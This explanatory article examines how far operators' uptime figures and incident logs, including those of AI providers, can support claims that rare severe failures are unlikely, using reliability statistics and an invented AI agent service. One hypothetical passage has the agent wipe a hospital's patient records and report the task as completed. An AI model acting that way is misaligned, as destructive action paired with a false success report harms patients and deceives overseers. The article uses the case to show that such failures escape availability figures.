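# What an Operator's Own Reliability Record Shows About Rare, Severe Failures

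## What is an operator's reliability record, and what is it used to prove?

An operator's reliability record is a history of availability or incidents that the organisation running a system collects, classifies and publishes itself. Operators of cloud services, aircraft, power plants, driverless cars and AI models keep such records. People routinely use them to see whether a service is working and whether it has been getting better or worse. Operators also use them to argue that a system which has run for years with few interruptions, or with no reported incident, is unlikely to fail severely in future. A severe failure is a rare event that does far more harm than the ordinary faults in the record, such as a collision compared with a delay.

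Engineers have long made this argument. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an American study of how to show that software deserves trust, notes that people widely offer extensive prior use as evidence for components in critical settings. It also warns that complex software has so many possible internal states that several years of use by millions of people may never reach some of them.

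### Two kinds of record

Operators publish two measures of reliability. The first is availability, or uptime, which is the share of time or requests in which a service responds as specified. The second is a count of incidents, which is often zero for severe failures.

The public status page of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, gives both uptime percentages and a dated incident log. On 26 August 2026, it showed 90-day uptime of 99.36% for the chat site and 99.46% for the interface through which other companies' software calls the models (Anthropic, 2026). Five of the fifteen days from 12 to 26 August were marked as having no reported incidents. The entries for the other ten describe interruptions of service, including failed logins, raised error rates and degraded performance. None of them concerns what the models did when they responded. This omission is reasonable,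 because a status page exists so that customers can check whether the service is working, but it matters if someone cites the page as evidence about severe failures.

Protecting users can lower a service's availability. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, compares two faults in an application that stores people's contacts. In the first, profile pictures sometimes fail to load. In the second, one user sees another user's private contacts. Google's engineers would fix the first quickly and leave the service running, but for the second they would think it right to take the whole service down while they debugged it and cleaned up. An operator that did this would report lower availability than one that kept the service running while contacts leaked.

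### Who relies on the record

Availability is often the figure that matters most to customers, and it is the right one for a company that wants to know whether a service will be working when it is needed. Google may promise business users of its office software 99.9% availability each quarter, with contractual penalties for falling short. Buyers of AI services have begun to make similar comparisons, according to the Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). Anthropic had reported availability of around 99.05% for its programming interface over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, which the institute considered substandard for enterprise use.

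Regulators also use operators' records, but seldom take them on trust. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, receives performance data from plant licensees every quarter, inspects plants to verify the data, and assesses each plant using both the data and the inspection results. The NRC notes that licensees report these indicators voluntarily.

In aviation, a manufacturer seeking approval for software in an aircraft can offer the software's "service history", the record of its use so far, as supporting evidence. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found the idea simple in theory but "extremely problematic" in practice, because questions kept arising about how to measure past performance and how relevant it was to the new use. *Final Report for Software Service History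 and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), written for the same agency, turned the existing guidance into step-by-step decision diagrams, in which most paths end with the assessor discarding the service history.

Insurers and forecasters have a harder question to answer, because they need the probability of an event that may never have happened to this operator. Insurers need it to price cover, and forecasters need it to say how likely the event is next year. A clean record is a tempting starting point for both, partly because they may have little other evidence.

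In an invented example, an AI agent service uses an AI model to carry out tasks for customers by operating their software. The service completes 10 million tasks in two years. Its operator reports 99.95% availability and no severe incident, and concludes that a severe failure is unlikely. Its ordinary faults are timeouts and tasks that need a second attempt. A severe failure might be an agent wiping a hospital's patient records.

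### Failure rates and exposure

Anyone checking the operator's conclusion has to count severe failures separately. The National Research Council gives the example of a railway signal. A railway might tolerate a wrong "stop" once every 10,000 hours, since it only causes delay, but a wrong "go" only once every 100 million hours, since it might cause a fatal accident. A signal that just met both limits would show 10,000 wrong stops for every wrong go, so nearly all of the errors in its overall error rate would be ones that only cause delay.

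Exposure is the amount of activity during which a failure could have occurred, measured in hours, miles, tasks or demands. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Engineers usually state it per hour for equipment that runs continuously, and per demand for equipment that operates only when needed, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. Each occasion when it is needed is a demand. To convert between the two rates, an assessor must know how often demands occur. The National Research Council imagines a protection system that must fail no more than once in a thousand demands, assuming at most ten demands a year. That allows about one failure a century. If there are actually a hundred demands a year, the same rate per demand results in about one failure a decade.

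How strict a failure rate is depends on how often the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cite a requirement of one failure in 10 million demands for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. That is a very demanding target for equipment that rarely has to act. The agent service completes 5 million tasks a year, so at one severe failure per 10 million tasks it would have one every two years on average.

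Exposure should also include only the time or tasks in which the failure could happen. The NRC, for example, tracks unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours in which a reactor is critical, meaning that it is sustaining a chain reaction, so idle hours don't count. Ferrell and Ferrell raise the case of software that works only during landing. A manufacturer that counted every flight hour as exposure would include long stretches in which the software did nothing. The agent service has the same problem. If only one task in a hundred lets the agent delete anything important, then only 100,000 of its 10 million tasks count as exposure for a disastrous deletion.

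### "None reported" and "none occurred"

A failure enters the published count only if someone notices it, recognises what it is and reports it, and the operator decides it belongs there. The reporting probability is the chance that a severe failure, once it has happened, appears in the published record.

Food poisoning shows how low such a probability can be. *About Salmonella Infection*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates that doctors diagnose only 1 in 30 *Salmonella* infections, since most people with food poisoning do not go to a doctor. Suppose thirty people in a town catch the infection in one month, and each independently has a 1-in-30 chance of being diagnosed. There is about a 36% chance that doctors diagnose none of them, in which case the town's health office would truthfully report no cases for that month.

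Severe failures may be more likely to be reported than stomach upsets. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, so its reporting probability must be close to one. But a customer may never find out that an AI agent sent a confidential file to the wrong person. Even users who notice a fault do not always keep reporting it. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that people may stop mentioning a problem once they have found a way around it, and that a vendor may not ask to hear about repeat occurrences.

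Engineers call operation failure-free when no failure of the stated kind occurred during the exposure. The agent service's operator has reported no severe incidents in 10 million tasks. How strongly this supports a claim of failure-free operation depends on the reporting probability, which the operator has not published and may not know.

### When a clean record is evidence of safety

A reliability record is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous system would have been less likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the record if the system is safe by its probability if the system is dangerous. An assessor multiplies the odds they gave the system of being safe before seeing the record by this ratio to get the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

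Suppose the agent service is either safe, averaging one severe failure per billion tasks, or dangerous, averaging one per 10 million. Suppose too that failures are independent and that the operator publishes every one. The chance of completing 10 million tasks over two years without a severe failure is 99% if the service is safe and about 37% if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 37, or roughly 2.7. After such a record, someone who started at even odds should put the probability that the service is safe at about 73%.

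The ratio depends heavily on the assumption about publishing. If the reporting probability were one half, the dangerous version would show a clean record about 61% of the time, and the ratio would drop to about 1.6. With the *Salmonella* figure of 1 in 30, the ratio would be 1.03, and the record would be almost useless for distinguishing between the two possibilities.

A clean record would still be useful evidence against higher failure rates. A service that failed severely once in a million tasks would have had about 1 chance in 22,000 of completing 10 million without a failure, so if reporting is complete, the clean record nearly rules out that rate. The strength of the evidence depends on the failure rate the assessor assumes for a dangerous system, and the ratio is meaningless until "safe" and "dangerous" are each defined by a figure.

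The 99.95% availability figure is even weaker evidence. If the safe and dangerous versions run on the same servers and suffer the same outages, both will have 99.95% availability, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The figure could be some evidence if outages and severe failures shared causes, but the operator would have to show that they do.

### From the record to the claim

Ferrell and Ferrell sort their questions about aircraft software under problem reporting, operation, environment and time. Much the same questions apply to any operator's record. To get from "99.95% available, no severe incident reported" to "a severe failure is unlikely", the operator of the agent service needs four steps:

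1. The record measures the right thing. It has to count severe failures, or else something whose frequency rises and falls with theirs.

2. There is enough exposure. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, a given amount of failure-free operation supports a particular claim at a particular level of confidence. A stricter claim needs more of it.

3. The future resembles the past. The system, its users and the conditions of use must stay close to those that produced the record. In an illustration from Ferrell and Ferrell, 10,000 copies of a program may be in use while only 10 of them are doing work similar to the proposed use, and then only those 10 should count.

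4. The record is complete. Severe failures must have had a high chance of reaching it, and the operator must not have left out the bad stretches. The aviation standard behind the handbook asks for an unbroken period of service for this second reason.

Each step can fail separately. For example, a complete and honest record of 10 million tasks is a poor guide to next year's reliability if the operator replaces the model next month.

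## What does an uptime percentage measure?

An uptime percentage is good service divided by total demanded service, according to *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020), a study of Google's office software. Different operators count these quantities differently, so users of two services with the same percentage may have had quite different experiences.

### Three formulas

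In its simplest form, an uptime percentage is uptime divided by total time. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a service with 99.99% availability can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. The invented agent service reports 99.95% over two years, or 17,520 hours, which corresponds to 8.76 hours of downtime.

Engineers can also calculate the same percentage from how often a service fails and how long it takes to recover. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) defines availability as MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR). MTTF, the mean time to failure, is the average time a service runs before an outage, and MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time it takes to recover. If the agent service runs for 1,000 hours on average before failing and takes half an hour to recover, its availability is 1,000 / 1,000.5, or 99.95%. Running for 10,000 hours and taking five hours to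 recover gives the same result. The paper points out that three complete outages of 20 minutes each are enough to miss a stricter target of 99.99% for the year.

The third formula divides successful requests by total requests. Google generally uses this formula because a service that runs in many places at once is almost never completely down. At 99.99%, a system that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them. If the agent service's operator counts tasks instead of hours, 99.95% means 5,000 of the 10 million tasks failed.

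Companies adapt these formulas. When Hauer and colleagues surveyed them, Microsoft divided uptime by total time for its office software, and Slack, a workplace chat service, weighted downtime by how many users an incident affected. Amazon's cloud business averaged the error rates of five-minute intervals, so a quiet interval at night counted as much as a busy one. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a Microsoft platform for running AI models, where the company counts successes as a share of valid requests and excludes problems on the customer's side. This exclusion is sensible, but the operator decides which requests were valid.

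Any formula based on time also needs a rule for when a service is down. Google's contract for its office software defined downtime as a user error rate above 5%. Hauer and colleagues note that under this rule, an error rate of 5.1% counts the same as one of 99%. An error rate of exactly 5% doesn't count as downtime, so a service could fail one request in twenty all year and still have a recorded uptime of 100%.

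### Whose requests count

Counting requests avoids the threshold, but it gives the most weight to the users who send the most. The most active users of Google's office software were about 1,000 times more active than the least active. In one dataset Hauer and colleagues examined, 1% of users generated 62% of all events. If the other 99% had lost the service entirely and kept trying at their usual rate, the success ratio would still have been 62%.

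People also send fewer requests during an outage, since many give up and only check now and then whether the service is back. Suppose users send 1,000 requests an hour when a service works and 100 an hour when it does not. If it is down for three hours and then up for three, it succeeds on 3,000 requests out of 3,300, or 91%, although it was down half the time. Software that keeps retrying can have the opposite effect and make an outage look worse than it was. At one customer with more than 100,000 users, an outside program that copied people's mailboxes could not handle the largest ones and kept retrying. The failed requests lowered the success ratio for the whole customer, though the fault affected only a handful of people, who could still read their email.

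Hauer and colleagues designed a measure called user-uptime to deal with both problems. They count the time between a user's consecutive requests as uptime if the first request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. If the gap is longer than a cutoff, which for Gmail is 30 minutes, they assume the user has gone away and count it as neither. They then divide the total uptime of all users by their total uptime and downtime combined.

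Suppose a customer of the agent service submits tasks at 9:00, 9:10, 9:15, 9:20 and 9:30 and none after that, and the tasks at 9:10 and 9:15 fail. The ten minutes from 9:10 to 9:20 are downtime and the other twenty are uptime, so user-uptime is 67%. The success ratio is three out of five, or 60%. If the customer's software had retried every second from 9:10 to 9:20, the success ratio would have fallen to almost zero, while user-uptime would have stayed at 67%.

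To test user-uptime, Hauer and colleagues simulated 10,000 users over an hour that included a 15-minute outage in which every request failed, so true availability was 75%. The success ratio and user-uptime were both about 75%, but user-uptime varied much less between simulations. When the simulated users retried failed requests, the success ratio was too low, while user-uptime remained accurate.

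### Many short outages or one long one

A single percentage also does not show how long each outage lasted. Hauer and colleagues compare a service that works badly for ten seconds every hour with one that works badly for six hours once a quarter. Over the roughly 2,184 hours in a quarter, the ten-second faults also add up to about six hours, so both services have an availability by time of roughly 99.7%. Users can get past a ten-second fault by trying again, but they lose most of a working day to a six-hour outage. The agent service's 99.95% could mean 43 seconds of failure every day for two years, or a single outage of nearly nine hours.

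Windowed user-uptime separates these cases. Hauer and colleagues calculate availability over windows of every length, from one minute to the whole month or quarter. For each length, they slide the window along the record and keep the worst result. One service had 99.991% availability over a quarter, and no window of a minute or longer was worse than 92%. The worst results improved rapidly for windows longer than about two hours, so engineers could tell that the worst episode had lasted about that long.

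Google found the method useful for distinguishing between its own products. Its file-storage service, Drive, and its chat service, Hangouts, both had 99.972% availability over one month, based on figures that Google rescaled before publishing. Much of the downtime at Hangouts came from a single four-hour episode, while Drive had a steady series of short faults that would continue every month until engineers fixed the cause.

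### How operators fill in a status page

Customers usually see a status page rather than request logs or windows. On it, the operator gives each of its services a label. Anthropic's labels are operational, degraded performance, partial outage, major outage and maintenance. During an incident, staff post notices as they investigate and fix the problem, and they often add the exact times later. *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (Anthropic, 2026), the entry for an outage on 28 April, gives the period of impact as 17:34 to 18:52 UTC in a notice posted seven minutes after the outage ended. The first notice can come hours after a problem starts. Anthropic (2026) dated the start of a fault with Apple sign-in on its iPhone app to 00:29 UTC on 14 November, but first posted about it at 07:11.

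The label an operator gives an incident may affect how much of it counts as downtime. OpenAI's *User may experience errors in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an incident on 5 March, labelled "degraded performance", that lasted five hours from the first notice to the last. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% uptime for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026, which allows about 1.9 hours of downtime over 90 days. If that period included 5 March, most of the incident cannot have counted as full downtime.

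A status page can also fail along with the service. On 28 February 2017, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost its S3 storage service in Northern Virginia, on which many of its other services relied. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) explains that an S3 team member investigating a slow billing system entered a command incorrectly at 9:37 in the morning and removed far more servers than intended. AWS then had to completely restart the subsystem that indexed where every stored object was and the one that allocated space for new objects. S3 was not back to normal until 1:54 in the afternoon.

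For the first two hours of the outage, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its dashboard because the tool for doing so depended on S3. Staff instead posted updates on Twitter and in a banner at the top of the dashboard. A customer who checked only the individual statuses during that time would not have learned of the outage.

AWS said it was proud of S3's long record of availability. It also disclosed that it had not completely restarted the two subsystems in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously since then, and the restart took longer than AWS expected. Years of good uptime had given the company no experience of restarting the system at its current size. An outage of four hours and 17 minutes equals almost five years of the downtime allowed at 99.99% availability.

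### Why incident counts are hard to compare

An incident count depends on which incidents the operator thinks are worth publishing. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) collected the public reports of three large cloud providers. It found 774 from AWS for 2016 to 2022, 2,186 from Google for 2016 to 2021, and 127 from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for 2019 to 2024. Google therefore published about 17 times as many reports a year as Microsoft, but its cloud is unlikely to have failed 17 times as often. The providers offer different services, but they probably also differ in how serious an incident must be before they publish a report.

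Microsoft's internal numbers support this explanation. Ranganathan and colleagues counted 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a single platform for running AI models. Chu and colleagues found fewer public Azure reports than that covering six years. About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model, so Microsoft may have seen no need to inform anyone else.

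Other companies publish much smaller incidents. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic posted an entry about four minutes of overload errors on two models. A provider with the same reliability that posted only outages of half an hour or more would have a shorter list.

Monitoring vendors, which sell outage alerts, also publish outage counts. StatusGator's *Anthropic Outage History* lists 326 outages since January 2025, and IsDown's *Claude Outage History* (2026) lists 183 since October 2025. Vendors have a commercial reason to find outages, and some of their lists include faults that few customers would notice, such as IsDown's entry for a 21-hour fault in the pages where customers check their usage. But vendors sometimes catch outages that an operator leaves out, such as a 35-minute Claude outage that StatusGator says Anthropic never officially acknowledged.

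Vendors' figures can differ widely from the operator's even when both come from the same page. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's status page, shows an incident open for 371 of the 720 hours in June 2026. Anthropic's figure for its programming interface is 99.46% uptime over the 90 days to 26 August, a period that includes all of June. That allows less than 12 hours of downtime. The two figures can both be right, because an incident may stay open while nearly everything works. *OpenAI vs. ChatGPT*, by another vendor, Pulsetic, gives OpenAI an uptime of only 87.26% over 90 days, possibly because it counts open incidents as downtime.

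### What goes wrong in AI services

Two studies of Microsoft's internal records give more detail than any status page. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) sorted severe incidents from between June 2020 and February 2024 by their main symptom. In 49.8%, the service was slow or partly failing, and in 35.7%, Microsoft or its customers could not get a model or its resources running. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", meaning that the service returned a bad result without any error. Most of these were poor answers. In 3.8% of the severe incidents, the filters for harmful content malfunctioned, either letting it through or blocking harmless requests.

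A measure that counts error codes would record an invalid inference as a success. Automatic monitors also have trouble detecting problems like these. People, such as customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues note that users often had to report invalid inferences. They attribute the difference partly to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

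Ranganathan and colleagues found that monitors caught about 74% of their 156 incidents before customers reported them. The inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, caused about 60% of the incidents, mostly through timeouts or a shortage of computing resources. Only about 3% of incidents involved invalid output from a badly configured model. That is much lower than the 14.5% in the earlier study, but the two studies classified incidents differently, and bad output may be less likely to trigger a high-severity alert.

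An uptime percentage also depends on where in the system the operator measures success. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a case in which long requests timed out before the customer received a response, but the back-end servers eventually recorded them as successful. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host openly available models, treats the quality of an interface separately from its raw availability, because an interface that nominally works can still return the wrong status code or an empty error message.

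### The latest figures from AI providers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish uptime for their chat services and programming interfaces. The hours of downtime below assume periods of 90 days.

| Provider and period | Chat service | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% (25.5 hours) | 99.17% (17.9 hours) |
| Anthropic, to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% (13.8 hours) | 99.46% (11.7 hours) |
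| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% (1.9 hours) | 99.99% (0.2 hours) |

Anthropic's service became more available over the summer. OpenAI reports much higher availability, but for an earlier period, and it warns that its figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error. A customer who depends on one model may have had much lower availability than the average. Customers who already use both services would get a better comparison from their own request logs.

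### A service can be available and harmful

Suppose the agent wipes a hospital's patient records and reports that it completed its task. The agent service's operator would count this as one of its 9,995,000 successful tasks. Even if the operator later reclassified it as a failure, availability would fall only from 99.95% to 99.94999%, because the formula gives the loss of the records the same weight as a timeout.

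IsDown's *Model output quality* (2025), a vendor's copy of Anthropic's notice, describes a milder failure, in which a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from 5 August to 4 September 2025. Affected customers still got answers, but worse ones. Anthropic opened an incident in September, about a month after the bug first appeared.

Stopping a dangerous service lowers its availability, as in Google's example of the leaked contacts. If the agent service's operator discovered the risk to hospital records and shut the whole service down for 48 hours, the service's two-year availability would drop from 99.95% to about 99.68%. The operator might avoid this drop by classifying the shutdown as maintenance. Google, for instance, used to schedule outages of the site where advertisers managed their campaigns, and counted them separately from unplanned downtime.

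Withdrawing a model may barely affect an uptime percentage. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the incident as minor and shows it still open after about ten hours. The suspension fell within the 90 days for which Anthropic reported 99.46% uptime for its programming interface, which allows less than 12 hours of downtime from all causes. Unless Anthropic restored the models very soon after those ten hours, the suspension cannot have counted as full downtime, presumably because its other models kept working.

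### Does good uptime indicate good engineering?

An operator could reply that uptime is still indirect evidence, because competent engineers who keep a service running are also likely to prevent severe failures. This is partly right. Treynor and colleagues recommend releasing changes gradually, monitoring closely and making it easy to reverse a bad release, and these practices would also limit the damage from a harmful update to an AI model. The two kinds of failure also share some causes. Chen and colleagues found that faulty processors could make a model produce gibberish as well as disrupt the service. Hauer and colleagues report that Google's teams trace the causes of brief outages and fix them before they lead to larger ones, but give no figures for how often this works.

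Uptime also reflects how reliable an operator wants to be. Google treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, since exceeding it by much would waste effort that could go into new features. Its teams have an "error budget", the amount of failure that the target allows, and can keep releasing changes until they use it up. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its business software because YouTube needed to develop quickly. So an uptime of 99.95% may reflect an operator's priorities more than its competence. Treynor and colleagues advise settling for less than perfect reliability, except in antilock brakes and pacemakers.

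Microsoft's records test the reply better because they allow a comparison within one company. Its monitors detected 86.3% of incidents in its other cloud services and 61.7% in its AI services. Microsoft's skill at running ordinary cloud services evidently did not automatically make it as good at detecting failures in its AI services. The gap may have narrowed since then as the AI services matured.

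A direct test would compare many operators' uptime with how often their systems caused serious harm. Neither Microsoft study did this, so an assessor has to guess how much weight uptime deserves. Suppose 80% of operators with safe services achieve 99.95% uptime, and 60% of those with dangerous services do too. The likelihood ratio would be 1.33, and an assessor who started at 50% should raise their probability that the agent service is safe to 57%.

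## How much can a period without failures show if the record is complete?

Suppose the operator publishes every severe failure, and neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Real records seldom meet either condition, so these assumptions favour the operator. The remaining question is how low a failure rate a run of successes can establish statistically.

### The rule of three

Suppose too that every task has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in a severe failure, and that tasks fail independently. The chance that one task passes safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tasks in a row do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. An assessor can look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and rule out anything higher at 95% confidence. This value is the upper confidence bound, and it solves the equation

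(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The approximation is already close at 100 clean tasks, where the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%.

For the agent service's 10 million clean tasks, the bound is 3 severe failures per 10 million tasks. At 5 million tasks a year, that allows an average of 1.5 severe failures a year. A service with that failure rate would go two years without a severe failure about one time in twenty.

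The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not a forecast. But the clean record alone can't show that the rate is that low.

Engineers usually assume that failures in a continuously running system occur at a constant average rate λ. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of no failures in time *t* as e^(−λ*t*). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives λ = 3/*t*, which is again 1.5 failures a year when *t* is two years. The same formula applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of years.

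Two years without a failure give the same yearly bound for any service, however many tasks it handles, as long as use continues at the same pace. Suppose, as before, that only 100,000 of the 10 million tasks let the agent delete anything important. The bound per task is much weaker for those tasks, at 3 in 100,000, but the service handles only 50,000 of them a year, so the yearly bound is still 1.5 disastrous deletions. A larger service can show a lower failure rate per task, but it also has more tasks that could go wrong each year.

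### A test for a nuclear reactor

Claiming 99% confidence takes a longer record, because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The utility wanted to show that the software would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. If it failed at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would drop below 1% after 4,603 demands. The plan was for 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler shutdown system that did not use software.

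If the software failed once, it would need 6,636 demands in total to support the same claim. Littlewood and Wright also point out that if engineers restarted the 4,603-demand test after each failure, the software would eventually pass, however unreliable it was. They solve this by counting earlier failures in later tests, so that a failure early in one test makes the next test longer.

They also warn against treating a 99% bound as sufficient. Someone who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 still has 1% doubt, and the bound doesn't limit how high the probability could be in that case. The software might fail on every demand. To predict how the software will perform, an assessor also needs a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the failure probability held before seeing the test. A common choice, the uniform prior, treats every failure probability from 0 to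 1 as equally plausible. After 4,602 demands without a failure, this prior gives a 99% chance that the software handles the next 46 correctly, but only an 82% chance that it handles the next 1,000.

### Which failure rates can two clean years tell apart?

Suppose a dangerous service averages D severe failures a year and a safe one averages S. After *t* years without a severe failure, the likelihood ratio favoring the safe service is e^((D − S)*t*), so the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates multiplied by the length of the record.

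If the dangerous service averages one severe failure a year and the safe one averages one every ten years, their chances of two clean years are 14% and 82%. The likelihood ratio is about 6, so an assessor who started at even odds should be 86% confident after two clean years that the service is safe. A customer worried about yearly disasters could reasonably take comfort from this.

Suppose instead that the two possible rates are one severe failure every 50 years and one every 1,000 years. The chances of two clean years are then 96% and 99.8%, a ratio of only about 1.04, so an assessor who gave the lower rate a 50% probability should raise it to 51%. The operator would need about 95 clean years to reach a ratio of 6. But the difference between these rates matters a great deal if a single failure could kill people, or if hundreds of operators run similar services.

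### From near-ignorance to even odds

The best-known treatment of this problem is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for critical aircraft systems. They considered so strict a requirement reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

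They imagined an assessor who knows almost nothing about a program except that it has run for some time, *t*₀, without failing. To represent near-ignorance, they treated every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. A clean record makes each rate λ less plausible by a factor of e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates lose nearly all their weight and low ones keep most of it. Averaging over what is left gives a simple formula for the chance of a further time *t* without failure:

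*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of no further failure is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. An assessor who started from near-ignorance would therefore give the agent service even odds of another two clean years, a two in three chance of a clean next year, and only a one in six chance of ten more clean years. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the assessor would first have to see a billion clean hours.

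Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since assessors nearly always know something about how a program was developed. They therefore ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to expect a million hours without failure after seeing only 1,000. In one of their examples, the assessor has to believe before the test that the program has a 45.8% chance of running a million hours without failure. The 1,000 failure-free hours raise this only to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from what the assessor already believed.

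Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers tried to fix the cause of each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving engineers to look for rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A copy with one of those faults would have a 99.96% chance of running for two years without an error from that fault.

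### Testing for a million years

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a test would take. They considered a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

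Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 10 billion hours, a rate that engineers could calculate without testing for it directly. But programmers may make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

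A long test without a joint failure could easily hide this problem. If two versions failed together once every 10 million hours on average, a test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom have to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. They doubt this helps much in practice, because slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer.

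Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but now the doubt was whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test would reliably detect failures. For example, an operator could run the AI agent through millions of simulated tasks, but would also need an automatic way to tell a harmless deletion from a disastrous one. Some requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B.

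Littlewood and Strigini also corrected two readings of their work. Some people had cited it as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim was possible. They had never proposed one, and thought the limit depended on the system and on the evidence people could collect about it. Others used similar arguments to defend certifying aircraft software without estimating its chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because they saw no way to settle which engineering practices give more assurance without such estimates. They said that if they were writing the paper again, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

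### A 1 in 10,000 claim about a coding agent

Similar claims now appear in work on AI safety. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, a fictional robotics company wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, defined as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

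The draft is an exercise, and much of its evidence does not exist yet. One of the unresolved problems it lists is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target. Still, it is a useful example of the kind of claim a company might want to make.

If the company relied on operating experience alone, it would need 30,000 clean quarters under the rule of three (3 ÷ 1/10,000). That is 7,500 years for one company, or one year for 7,500 companies that all used the same agent in the same way. Two clean years at a single company are only eight quarters, which rule out a chance of harm above about 31% a quarter.

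Even these figures are optimistic, because the draft counts harm over the whole lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. A robot might injure someone years after the agent wrote the faulty line, so the company could not confirm that a quarter had no failures until the robots containing that quarter's code were out of use.

Barrett and colleagues' draft depends mainly on checks that catch harmful code and on physical limits that stop a robot from hurting people. They do not propose to rely on operating experience.

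### What other evidence can add

Besides the record, most operators would cite the system's design, the results of their tests and checks, and the performance of similar systems. If this evidence justifies a strong prior, a much shorter record may be enough.

Experience with similar systems is the most familiar kind of additional evidence. Some complex products have proved extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. An operator might argue that because its methods have always produced reliable systems, they have probably done so again.

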